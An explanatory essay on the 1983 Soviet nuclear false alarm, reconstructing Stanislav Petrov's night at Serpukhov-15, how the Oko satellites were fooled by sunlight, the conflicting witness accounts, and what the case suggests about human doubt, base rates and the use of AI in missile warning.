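# The 1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm: human doubt and AI warning systems

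## How missile warning works, and what counts as a false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles that carry nuclear warheads between continents). The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false and told his superiors. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered it. In the standard account, his judgement prevented a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls the episode arguably the best-known accident in the Soviet early-warning system.

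An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches and report them to commanders. During the Cold War, only the United States and the Soviet Union built such systems and gave them a prominent place in their nuclear planning, according to Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). The Soviet record is patchy. Almost no documents on accidents exist, and Podvig, who has studied these forces since the early 1990s, relies largely on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. Accounts of several steps in the Soviet chain of command are therefore reconstructions, and some of the equipment analysts describe may have arrived after 1983.

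### From launch to leader

The first sign of a missile launch is heat from the exhaust. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in the exhaust radiate strongly at certain infrared wavelengths, and a satellite with an infrared telescope can detect that radiation almost as soon as the missile is on its way. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight at those wavelengths, so the Earth looks dark and the exhaust stands out against it.

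The computer receives a stream of brightness readings, nearly all of them from clouds, snow and sea. The American satellites of the period filtered these in two steps. A reading first had to exceed a set threshold. Software then compared it with readings of the same patch of ground, about a kilometre across, from ten seconds earlier and later. A missile would usually have moved to another patch in that time, while a bright cloud would have stayed roughly where it was. Soviet satellites sent essentially all their raw data to computers on the ground for filtering. The Soviet system also graded its alarms. Podvig gives "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch" as examples.

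The alarm then went to the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control station about 70 km southwest of Moscow, whose job was to validate any launch report. Each satellite also carried several smaller telescopes, which most likely gave the operators a wide-angle picture in infrared and visible light. The officer could compare the computer's output with this picture, but it came from the same spacecraft and was taken in the same sunlight.

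Serpukhov-15 sent its reports to the command posts of the early-warning forces, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, which directed the armed forces. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes how duty officers at these posts used whatever information they had to judge whether the signal was credible. It adds that if the number of apparent launches exceeded some minimum, the signal might have gone to the highest levels automatically, without confirmation. Fewer people would then have had a chance to question a large false alarm than a small one.

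Once the General Staff had validated the alarm, its duty officer would have set up a conference call. Analysts believe the call had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff, and Podvig thinks the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. In peacetime the Soviet launch system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. If the participants agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which brought the system into working condition but did not order a launch.

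### Why two kinds of sensor are better than two of the same kind

A radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. An ordinary radar's pulses travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a radar in Russia can't detect a missile launched from Montana until it climbs above the horizon. By then most of the flight is over. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, wrote that radars gave about ten minutes' warning of an ICBM attack, compared with about thirty from satellites. The United States gained some time by placing radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska, but the Soviet Union had none outside its own territory. It also built over-the-horizon radars, which bounced their signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, but they never played a significant part in the system.

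Radar detects missiles later than satellites do, but it fails for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can look like rocket exhaust in an infrared telescope, but it doesn't produce a radar echo of a warhead. Independent confirmation means agreement from a second sensor that works on a different physical principle and so is unlikely to fail in the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two sensors raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will raise one on the same night about once in a million nights. If the same glints of sunlight trigger both sensors, that will happen on close to one night in a thousand, and the second sensor adds almost no protection against false alarms.

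Two satellites of the same design fall somewhere between these cases. Soviet planners had several satellites watch the same missile fields from different positions, which made the sun less likely to dazzle them all at once. From 1984 they added a backup in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the Earth. Forden and colleagues argue that with two such different viewing angles, at least one would always be free of reflections. Podvig notes that the backup was also vulnerable to glare. Different viewing angles would not protect against a fault in shared software.

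American officers call confirmation by two types of sensor "dual phenomenology", and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) describes it as a luxury that the Soviet Union did not really have. The radar network had gaps. Even where it had none, radar could not have confirmed a satellite report of an ICBM launch until the warheads rose above the radar horizon, so anyone assessing the report before then had to do so without the best evidence.

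### The Oko satellites

The Soviet satellite system was called Oko ("eye"). Its satellites flew in Molniya orbits, long ellipses that ranged from roughly 600 km to nearly 40,000 km above the Earth, and circled twice a day. Satellites move slowly at the far end of such an orbit, and from there each one could see American missile fields near the edge of the Earth's disc for about six hours a day. Continuous coverage therefore required at least four working satellites, and the full design had nine.

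American satellites looked down on the Earth. Oko looked across it. A missile that had risen five or ten miles would appear, in the description by Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, as a silhouette against the black of space, with no bright clouds or snow behind it. The condition for this is a matter of simple geometry. Seen from the missile when its engine stops, the satellite must stand no higher above the horizon than an angle α, where

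cos α = (R + h) / (R + H)

and R is the Earth's radius (6,378 km), h the height of the highest clouds (about 10 km) and H the height at which the engine stops. With H at 200 km, α comes to about 14 degrees. If the satellite stands any higher, the line of sight behind the missile runs into cloud tops.

The usual explanation for this design is that Soviet sensors could not pick out a launch against the ground. Theodore Postol of MIT, in Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), compares that task to finding an ant in a photograph of rocky terrain. Podvig accepts that sensors were part of the reason and adds two practical ones. A geostationary satellite placed to look down on the United States would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet soil, and the early satellites wore out too quickly to justify the more expensive launch.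 Whatever the reasons, the slanting view was a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it also meant that the telescopes pointed close to the sun at certain hours.

Oko was new in 1983 and had a poor record. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. The military accepted the system for limited service in 1978, when no more than two satellites were working at any time, and until 1981 their orbits were not aligned with the operational American missile bases. Oko began combat duty in 1982, with seven satellites in place. Podvig reports that spacecraft malfunctions and software problems continued after that.

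### Four outcomes

A warning system can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | An attack is happening | No attack is happening |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

These systems may have done the most good through correct silence. Forden and colleagues think the most important function of the American satellites up to 2000 was to assure leaders that nobody had launched anything. If the satellites show no launches, that is evidence against an alarm from another source.

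The same four outcomes apply to the person who assesses the report. In 1983 the satellite system produced a false alarm and Petrov correctly rejected it. Had the missiles been real, the same judgement would have been a miss. An officer who doubts a warning in effect applies a second threshold, which, like any other, increases the risk of missing a real attack.

With a given set of sensors, reducing false alarms tends to increase missed attacks, and vice versa. If engineers raise the brightness threshold, the system will mistake fewer clouds for missiles but miss more faint missiles. Requiring two sensors to agree has the same effect. If each independently misses one real attack in a hundred, the system will miss about two in a hundred. Reducing false alarms can also delay detection. At the infrared wavelengths that suppress reflected sunlight, sensors can't detect a missile until it is at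 least 10 km up, roughly a minute into its flight. When the Soviet system had to rely on radar without a satellite report, it may have applied stricter criteria and tracked the targets for longer before issuing a "missile attack" signal.

Better evidence can reduce false alarms and misses together, which eases the trade-off between them. It can come from a sharper telescope, a radar that closes a gap in coverage, or software that extracts more from the same readings. Forden and colleagues made a version of this point long before the current interest in AI. Because the Soviet satellites sent down everything they recorded, the ground stations could build a detailed archive of how clouds, snow and sunlight behave. Advanced processing of such data could increase sensitivity and also reduce false alarms.

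### Launch on warning

The harm a false alarm can do depends on how a state plans to respond to a warning. Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles after an attack is detected and before it lands. Missiles launched in time cannot be destroyed in their silos, so an enemy who knows this has less reason to strike first. But the policy is dangerous because it leaves so little time to decide. Podvig points out that the assessment and the decision have to become almost automatic, and that after a false alarm there might be little or no time to recognise the error, let alone correct it.

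A state that waits for the first explosions before retaliating has a crude but excellent test of whether an alarm is real, because no explosions follow a false alarm. Under launch on warning, people must decide before that test is possible, using sensor data alone.

Specialists disagree about how far the Soviet Union relied on launch on warning, and Podvig's emphasis has shifted. In 1994 he described it as a significant part of both countries' strategies and said the Soviet Union became capable of it in 1982, when Oko joined the command system. The 2001 chapter lists it among the main Soviet options. By 2025 Podvig was arguing that it had never been the primary option, and that after the preliminary command the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. How close the world came to war in 1983 depends heavily on which view is right.

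### The argument about AI

The Petrov case lends itself to an argument about artificial intelligence (AI), in the sense of software that learns from data how to classify signals or recommend an action. Set out in full, it runs:

1. In 1983 a person's doubt kept a false alarm from going up the chain of command as a real attack.
2. Had he reported the attack as real, nuclear war would have become much more likely.
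3. The case was no fluke: human doubt is one of the main defences against false alarms in general.
4. States will use AI in missile warning at points where it shapes what people believe about an attack.
5. People will doubt an AI warning less than Petrov doubted Oko, because it will usually be right.
6. AI will also speed up the process and leave people less time to doubt.
7. Nothing else, including the AI itself, will do the doubting in their place.

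Therefore AI in missile warning would remove a safeguard against nuclear war by mistake.

Either greater trust or less time could be enough to weaken the doubt, but the argument also depends on the claim that nothing would replace that doubt. Defenders of better warning reply that AI could produce fewer false alarms, and that earlier and clearer detection would give leaders more time to think.

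## What happened at Serpukhov-15 on 26 September 1983

September 1983 was one of the tensest months of the Cold War. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board, including an American congressman. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could hit the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. NATO was also preparing Able Archer, an autumn nuclear weapons exercise that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for an invasion, according to Forden and colleagues. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader since 1982, had previously run the KGB, the Soviet security service. *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017) describes him as known for his paranoia about an American strike on his missile silos. Hardliners in the Kremlin were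 increasingly convinced that an attack was imminent, according to GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017).

### The witnesses

Nearly everything known about the night comes from four Soviet officers who spoke about it years later. Of the four, only Petrov was in the control room when the alarm sounded. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces from 1967 to 1986, made the episode public. Nikolai Sobinov commanded the unit at Serpukhov-15 and reached its command post after Petrov had reported that the alarm was false. Yevgeny Gavrilin, then a colonel in the directorate that ordered such equipment for the Ministry of Defence, took part in an inquiry into a false alarm that was probably this one.

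*Зона ответственности* (*Zone of Responsibility*; Поздеев [A. F. Pozdeev], 2019) brings together the recollections of Votintsev, Sobinov and Gavrilin. Former colleagues produced the book for the centenary of Votintsev's birth, so the contributors had good reason to be kind to him and to the service. They also knew the system well, and they contradict one another often enough to suggest that nobody made their accounts agree.

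Votintsev's memoirs ran in a Russian military history journal in 1993, although popular accounts often date his disclosure to 1998. A Moscow newspaper also published an article about the night in 1993, and PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian article, dates the story's popularity in the Western media from that year. David Hoffman's report in the Washington Post followed in 1999. Votintsev placed the alarm in July 1983, both in the memoirs and in an interview with a journalist, so he was probably relying on memory.

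Petrov's own interviews don't always agree either. In 2015 he told Shuster that he hadn't wanted to be the one responsible for starting a third world war. That same year he told the Associated Press, in an interview The Times of Israel published as *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, that he had no time for such thoughts and was only trying to decide how reliable the computer's information was. He attributed the more dramatic version to the makers of a film about him. A state of mind is harder to remember accurately than a siren or a phone call, but the discrepancy is still a reason for caution about the finer details.

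### The night

Petrov was a 44-year-old engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, which maintained the software that turned satellite readings into launch reports. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time fine-tuning that software and regularly worked 12-hour shifts in the control centre to keep up with the system. He therefore knew more about Oko's weaknesses than most people who might have been on duty that night.

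Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a sign lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer was reporting an intercontinental ballistic missile on its way from the United States. Petrov stood up and saw his crew looking at him in confusion. He told The Times of Israel that they were close to panic, and that he realized that if panic set in, "then it's all over". Within minutes the siren sounded again for a second missile, and further reports brought the total to five.

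The computer also rated its own reports as very reliable. Petrov told Shuster that the satellites had reported the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty", and that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms. The rating presumably measured how well a signal matched the expected pattern of a launch, so it would also be high if something the designers had never thought of produced the right brightness in the right place.

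Petrov had a few ways to check the alarm. Sobinov, in Pozdeev's volume, recalls that Petrov weighed the whole situation, including reports from crew members at their stations. Popular accounts add that the satellites' telescopes did not confirm a launch. Ground radar had not confirmed one either, and Petrov trusted radar more than the satellites. But in the first minutes, real missiles would have been below the radar horizon.

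One sensor might have provided an earlier check. Votintsev reports that an over-the-horizon radar near Komsomolsk-on-Amur, in the Soviet Far East, had joined the warning system on 15 July 1983, ten weeks before the alarm. Radars of this type could in principle detect missiles over the United States soon after launch, but they performed poorly. Using a recalibrated mathematical model, engineers estimated that the radars had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of detecting a single missile, 40 to 50 per cent for a group, and close to 100 per cent for a mass launch. The absence of a detection would have been strong evidence against a mass attack, but such a radar would also have missed about half of all small-group launches. Neither Votintsev nor Sobinov mentions anyone consulting the Komsomolsk radar that night.

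Petrov told his superiors that the system was giving false information. He later put his odds of being right at 50-50, and The Times of Israel also describes him as far from certain when he made the report.

Petrov had to give an answer within minutes, but nobody could confirm his judgement until missiles launched at the time of the first alarm would have come into the radars' view. Radar could detect missiles only in the last ten to fifteen minutes of their flight, so this would have been fifteen to twenty minutes after the first alarm.

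### How sunlight produced five launches

It was the middle of the night at Serpukhov-15 but still daytime in Montana, where the United States kept intercontinental missiles around Malmstrom Air Force Base. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the positions of the satellite, the base and the sun. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km above northern Europe, close to the highest point of its orbit. In its view across the Arctic, the United States was a thin line at the edge of the Earth. By their calculation, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have pointed at the sun when the alarm sounded.

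Air normally absorbs most reflected sunlight at the wavelengths Oko's sensors used, but light reflected from high clouds passes through less air on its way to space and so loses far less of its strength. Clouds also usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one observer. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent a concentrated reflection towards the satellite. As the alignment shifted, different clouds began to reflect the light, and the computer reported one launch after another.

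Oko's slanting view also usually weakened reflected sunlight, because the light had to pass through more of the absorbing air. In this rare alignment, however, the same view helped produce a far stronger reflection than the designers had allowed for.

Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, and it depends on high clouds being over Montana that day. Petrov broadly supported it, telling Shuster that a six-month investigation had traced the error to sunlight reflecting off clouds. He compared this to a child playing with a mirror who happens to catch the system's eye. But he said this in 2015, long after the explanation was published, so his account may not be independent evidence for it.

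The officers in Pozdeev's volume describe the cause differently. Gavrilin recalls that the false report came as the area the satellite was observing passed between light and shadow. He thought the sensors were briefly dazzled, like a driver coming out of a dark tunnel. Votintsev also points to this boundary between day and night, called the terminator, and blames software that was not ready for periods of high solar activity. Neither man mentions clouds. All the accounts nonetheless involve the sun, and most also attribute the error to software that could not recognise the effect. That much is well supported, but the role of clouds, though the most plausible detail, has not been established.

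The repairs fit this diagnosis. Gavrilin proposed collecting data on many crossings of the day-night line and using them to "teach" the software to allow for the effect. Forden and colleagues consider the 1984 arrival of the geostationary backup over the eastern Atlantic consistent with their theory, and report that later hardware and software changes filtered out such events. According to Votintsev, by the mid-1980s the satellite system met its specifications and had become the most reliable part of Soviet early warning.

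### Where the accounts conflict

Two further sources complicate the story. The BBC's obituary of Petrov, *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77*, has a different version of what he did with the warnings. An unsigned list on the GlobalSecurity website, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, traces how far the launch data travelled. The main disagreements are these:

| Question | One version | Another version |
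|---|---|---|
| What did the computer report? | A mass launch (Votintsev) | Separate launches (Sobinov), five in all (Petrov) |
| Did Petrov tell his superiors? | No (BBC obituary) | Yes, he reported a false alarm (Petrov, Sobinov) |
| How far did the launch data go? | It stayed at Serpukhov-15 (Votintsev) | It reached the main warning command post (Sobinov) and possibly the General Staff (Forden and colleagues) |
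| Did he break orders? | Yes (popular accounts) | No, he followed his instructions (Sobinov) |
| Where did the launches appear to come from? | North Dakota (popular accounts) | Montana (Forden and colleagues) |

Petrov and Sobinov are more convincing than Votintsev on the number of missiles. Petrov was in the room, and Sobinov, who had no wish to embellish Petrov's story, recalls reports of individual launches. The system graded its alarms by the size of the apparent attack, so Votintsev may have been remembering the grade rather than the number of missiles. The number matters because Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that nobody would start a war with five missiles.

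The evidence clearly favours the version in which Petrov phoned to report a false alarm. He told both of his 2015 interviewers that he had reported this to his commanders, and Sobinov recalls the same. Sobinov is a useful witness because he dismisses the Western honours for Petrov as political speculation meant to play up a Russian military threat. The story that Petrov stayed silent probably grew out of the fact that he did not report an attack. Votintsev's statement that Petrov kept the false information from the main warning command post could easily have been taken to mean that he told nobody. Forden and colleagues write that Petrov "took no action", which is accurate if it means that he did not confirm the launches.

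It is less clear whether Petrov kept the alarm itself from going further. According to Sobinov, data on the launches went from Serpukhov-15 to the main command post of the early-warning forces, and Petrov then told that post the data were false. Votintsev says the data never left Serpukhov-15. Sobinov is the more reliable source because he commanded the unit, was at its command post that night, and gives the correct date. The GlobalSecurity list agrees with him, although it may draw on the same circle of veterans.

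Forden and colleagues suggest that the alert may also have gone automatically to the General Staff, because Petrov's later account implies that officers there were calling him for more information. The system's design makes this plausible, since Votintsev describes how the main command post automatically passed warnings to display panels used by the high command. But the main post first had to turn the satellite data into a warning of its own. According to the GlobalSecurity list, no false warning went out to the command points that were supposed to receive one, and Gavrilin remembers that the false report stayed inside the early-warning system. The calls to Petrov may have come from the main warning post instead. The best-supported account is that the data rose one level and stopped there, with an automatic alert to the General Staff possible but unproven.

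The first step of the argument about AI is less simple than it usually sounds, because Petrov's doubt did not physically block the launch data. The officers above him had the computer's report and, shortly afterwards, the judgement of Petrov, who was responsible for validating it. He gave them a reason to disbelieve the report, and it worked because they accepted his judgement.

There is little evidence that Petrov disobeyed orders. His task as duty officer was to validate launch reports, which makes sense only if he was allowed to reject them. Sobinov told Votintsev that night that Petrov and the whole crew had acted correctly under their instructions. A commander has an obvious interest in saying that his unit followed the rules, so this isn't conclusive, but nobody has produced an order that Petrov broke. In a 2013 BBC interview, Petrov said that colleagues with a purely military training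 would have followed instructions and reported a launch. This could suggest that he broke the rules, but he may have acted differently from other officers and still been within his authority.

Neither version of the missile field's location rests on eyewitness testimony. Sobinov says only that the launches appeared to come from US territory. Montana is better supported because Forden and colleagues derived it from the position of the satellite and the sun, but it is still a reconstruction.

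### The inquiry and the missing reward

When Sobinov arrived at the command post, a group of analysts was already investigating the cause. Votintsev arrived later. Sobinov briefed him on the false report and the crew's conduct, and recalls that Votintsev listened carefully, asked about some details and criticised nobody. They also brought in the designers, including Anatoly Savin, who was responsible for the whole satellite system. A working group of military officers and industry representatives then reviewed the evidence.

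Votintsev recalls that Colonel General Valentin Varennikov, the first deputy chief of the General Staff, led the formal inquiry, with Savin and Votintsev himself as his deputies. Savin had designed the system under investigation, and Votintsev commanded the people who operated it. The atmosphere was tense when Varennikov presented the findings to Dmitry Ustinov, the minister of defence, but Ustinov accepted the report and punished no one.

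Gavrilin writes in Pozdeev's volume that Votintsev, chain-smoking, kept the commission at Serpukhov working for three days and nights with almost no sleep. The fault had occurred aboard a spacecraft, so the investigators had only the surviving telemetry to work from. The military side tried to show that the equipment was to blame and the crew innocent, while the designers' representatives tried to blame the way the unit operated the system. Gavrilin, who represented the body that had ordered the equipment, argued that both sides were wrong and worried that their quarrel would obscure the real cause.

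He does not date the episode, but it was probably the 1983 false alarm, because the place, the people and the cause fit well enough. Some details don't match. He names Vitaly Shabanov, a deputy minister of defence, as head of the commission, and says Savin was away on leave. There may have been more than one inquiry, or he could be describing another false alarm. His three days and the six months that Petrov gave Shuster could both be right if the three days cover only the work at Serpukhov.

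If Gavrilin was describing this case, his account helps explain Petrov's complaint, reported by Forden and colleagues, that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for hardware that had been rushed into service. Some of the people in the room had a strong motive to blame the operators. But Petrov's own commander seems to have argued against blaming them, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in The Times of Israel that Votintsev failed to support Petrov at the time.

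By Petrov's account, Votintsev first praised him and promised him a reward. Petrov was then reprimanded for not recording the incident in the duty log, and the reward never arrived. He believed it was withheld because the false alarm had embarrassed his superiors and the influential scientists behind the system. If the army had honoured him for catching the error, he reasoned, it would have had to punish them for making it. In February 1984, less than five months after the alarm, Votintsev was made a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of the country's highest honours, for his services to Soviet defence. Nothing connects the award to the alarm, but it shows how little the affair damaged Votintsev, the man in charge.

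Petrov moved to a less sensitive post and left the army in 1984, but he denied that anyone had forced him out, and he went on to work for the institute that had developed the early-warning system. In the more dramatic version that is popular in the West, according to PIR Center, his decision ended his career. His public honours came from abroad, with an award from the Association of World Citizens in 2006 and the Dresden Prize in 2013. When Shuster telephoned him in 2015 and mentioned his heroism, Petrov called it nonsense and said he had just been doing his job.

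## Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018) points out that Petrov told his commanders the alarm was false before he could know that it was. He was right, but he could have been right by guessing. If he was only guessing, luck stopped the alarm in 1983, and the case gives little evidence about the value of human doubt.

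### What counts as doubt

Doubt here means judging that the evidence does not support the alarm, and it comes in degrees. If the computer rates an alarm as almost certain and an officer gives it even odds, he already doubts it, although he does not believe it is false.

Petrov did not distrust machines in general. Someone who did could have made the same phone call without doubt in this sense, because he would have rejected true alarms as readily as false ones. In a 2016 interview, GBH reports, Petrov remembered his posting to Serpukhov-15 as "beyond my wildest dreams" because it let him work with satellites and the latest technology. He also trusted radar.

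Doubting an alarm is also different from disobeying orders, since an officer can doubt an alarm and still pass it on as real because the rules require it. Petrov doubted the alarm, but whether he disobeyed is less clear. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), based on an interview with him, describes a protocol under which the duty officer had to decide from the computer's readouts alone. If that is accurate, Petrov broke a rule, though his unit's commander said he did not.

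Doubting an alarm is also different from being unwilling to start a war. An officer might think an attack was probably real and still refuse to help set off a nuclear response. Petrov's interviews conflict on whether such unwillingness influenced him. If it had been his only reason, he would have made the same decision even with hundreds of missiles on the screen and radar tracking every one.

### Too few missiles

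To test a reason for doubt, compare how often an officer would see the same evidence in a real attack and in a false alarm. The likelihood ratio puts this comparison into one number:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the attack is real / probability of the evidence if the alarm is false

Evidence supports the alarm if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence has no bearing on the question, however striking it seems.

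Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). He expected an American attack to come as a barrage that would cripple the Soviet Union. "You can do little damage with just five missiles," he said in an interview that Forden quotes.

Soviet planners reasoned similarly. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, Podvig (2003) explains that they built the warning system to detect a massive attack. They saw little need to detect a small one because they were confident that enough of their forces would survive it to retaliate. An American attack with five missiles would have provoked a nuclear power while leaving nearly all its weapons intact.

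Still, a first strike might begin with very few missiles, so "nobody starts a war with five missiles" is too strong. Forden describes how a single warhead, exploded high in the atmosphere, could blind radars ahead of the main attack. Russian radar crews saw a flight resembling this in 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket. An attacker might also aim a handful of missiles at the leadership, in what strategists call a decapitating strike. Podvig notes that Soviet command arrangements were potentially vulnerable to one, and that the system included backup command centres for this reason.

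Missiles from Montana would have been a poor choice for either purpose. They needed about half an hour to arrive, and they launched from missile fields that Oko was watching. A submarine close to the Soviet coast could have struck much sooner, and Oko could not see launches from submarine patrol areas. A small opening strike was possible, but one from Montana was much less likely.

The count also depended on when Petrov looked at it. The computer reported launches one after another, so the first minute of a massive attack might have looked much like the first minute of a small one. A count that stayed at five for several minutes would have been much better evidence of a false alarm than a single missile on the screen.

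According to a case study by Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, Petrov also assumed that a real attack would come from more than one base. This is sensible, since an error caused by conditions over one area would tend to show launches from that area alone. But five missiles could easily come from one base, so an officer who treated the number of missiles and their location as separate evidence would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

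### A new and faulty system

Petrov did not completely trust Oko because it was fairly new, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017). He had grounds for doubt, as Podvig lists two satellites lost in the three months before the alarm. Cosmos 1481 failed to reach its working orbit in July, and Cosmos 1456, launched in April, destroyed itself in August. The early satellites carried explosive charges that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed this way.

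These satellite losses are weaker evidence of a false alarm than they seem, because a satellite that has exploded can't report a missile. They made Oko more likely to miss an attack, but Petrov needed to know how often it reported launches that had not happened.

Petrov's own work gave him a stronger reason for doubt. Chatham House reports that he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks. He knew that people were still finding faults in its software, although he did not know that it handled reflected sunlight badly. An undiscovered error in the software could directly cause a false alarm.

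Oko was also too new to have operated in many unusual conditions. Forden thinks September 1983 may have been the first time since the system entered service that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up in this way. A new system's record covers only the conditions it has operated in, which is a good reason to be careful with it even if the record is clean.

However, Oko's faults would have been the same during a real attack. Petrov could use them to decide how much weight to give the system's alarms in general, but to judge this one he needed evidence specific to it, such as the number of missiles.

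### Nothing on radar, and nothing in the picture

Petrov also pointed out that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. In the first minutes, however, real missiles would still have been below the radar horizon, so radar would have detected nothing whether or not there was an attack. The lack of confirmation was therefore not evidence either way at that stage, even though radar was more reliable than the satellites.

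The lack of radar confirmation became evidence against an attack only once missiles would have risen into view. Petrov told the BBC that after 23 minutes he realised nothing had happened, and by then the lack of any sign of an attack was strong evidence that the alarm was false. When he made his decision, the missing radar data showed only that the alarm rested on a single kind of sensor. That was a reason not to believe the alarm fully, but it did not make the alarm any more likely to be false.

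The visual evidence is harder to assess. The BBC reports that a group of "satellite radar operators" told Petrov they had registered no missiles. These were probably the crew members watching the picture from the satellites' telescopes. If they had a clear view and would normally have seen a burning missile, their report was strong evidence against the alarm. But Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented visual checks, in which case the lack of a sighting was not evidence against an attack. The two accounts conflict as they stand, and the strength of this reason depends on which is right.

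Chatham House also mentions that Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the first warning, a detail popular versions leave out. The match should have made the alarm only somewhat more credible, since all the satellites shared a basic design and sent their data to the same ground software. It is also hard to reconcile with the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, in which the sun lined up with one particular satellite. If other satellites did agree, Petrov had more reason to believe the alarm than most accounts suggest.

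### An alert that looked too good

The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating, and Petrov said this made him more suspicious. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that he wasn't sure this one could have passed them all under the circumstances. Chatham House cites a later explanation that the system "technically could not give the highest degree of reliability" in those conditions.

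A perfect score on the checks was a good reason to doubt the alarm if a real missile, seen at that hour and from that angle, would normally have failed a few of them. In that case, a perfect score would be more typical of a malfunction than of a launch. A doctor might similarly doubt a blood test in which every value came out exactly average.

Doubting an alert because its rating is high is a kind of reasoning that can excuse any conclusion. If the highest rating made an attack less likely, at least some lower rating must have made it more likely. An officer who dismisses both weak and strong alerts because of their ratings isn't using the rating as evidence. No interview records what Petrov would have made of a middling score, so we can't tell whether he was using it that way. Only someone who knew the software well could have doubted the alarm because of its high rating.

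### The gut feeling and the even odds

Petrov also spoke of a feeling that something was wrong. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted by WGBH, links this feeling to the missile count, saying that five "didn't seem like enough." If Lewis is right, Petrov sensed the five-missile argument before he had put it into words, and the feeling shouldn't count as a separate reason.

Petrov's hunch may also have reflected his experience with the computer. People develop reliable intuitions when they practise a task often and learn quickly whether they were right. Petrov had that kind of practice with Oko's software, but no one had it with the opening minutes of a nuclear war. His hunch therefore deserved some weight on whether the computer was behaving normally, and much less on how the United States would attack.

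Chatham House suggests that Petrov may have settled on an interpretation without being aware of how uncertain the situation was. His own account suggests that he was aware. He told the BBC that he felt as if he was "sitting on a hot frying pan", and in several interviews he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

Taken literally, that figure means Petrov thought the attack was as likely to be real as not when he told his commanders it was false. The evidence, as he saw it, justified reporting serious uncertainty, but he reported a false alarm. One could defend his choice by comparing the consequences of the two possible errors. Mistakenly reporting an attack might contribute to a nuclear war, while most Soviet forces would survive five missiles if he dismissed a real one. But this defence relies on consequences instead of evidence that the alarm was false, so it moves back towards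 explaining his decision by his unwillingness to start a war.

Petrov may not have meant "fifty-fifty" literally. People often say it when they mean that they couldn't be sure, and he chose the number decades later, so it is weak evidence of what he thought at the time. It was probably also far too high as an estimate of the actual chance of an attack, for a reason not made clear in any of his interviews.

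### How rare attacks are

Petrov's reasons all concerned the alarm and left out the base rate, which is how likely an attack is before anyone considers the alarm. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the base rate matters.

Suppose an attack begins in 1 of every 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. A warning system detects 95 per cent of attacks, but it also gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours, or about once every six weeks. Only about 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real, although most people would call it a good system and many would assume that an alarm from it is probably real.

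In a hypothetical ten million hours of operation with 100 attacks, the system detects 95 of the attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 alarms are real, so the chance that any one alarm means an attack is about 1 per cent. False alarms far outnumber real ones because there are so many more hours without an attack.

The alarm reported five missiles. Suppose that 1 in 50 detected attacks and 1 in 2 false alarms produce that reading. The likelihood ratio is then 1/50 divided by 1/2, or 1/25. About 2 of the 95 real alarms show five missiles, compared with 5,000 of the false ones, so the chance of an attack falls to about 0.04 per cent.

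The same steps work as a formula. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, and each new piece of evidence multiplies them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of an attack start at about 1 to 100,000. The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.001, or 950, which raises the odds to about 1 to 105. The five-missile reading then lowers the odds by a factor of 25, to about 1 to 2,600.

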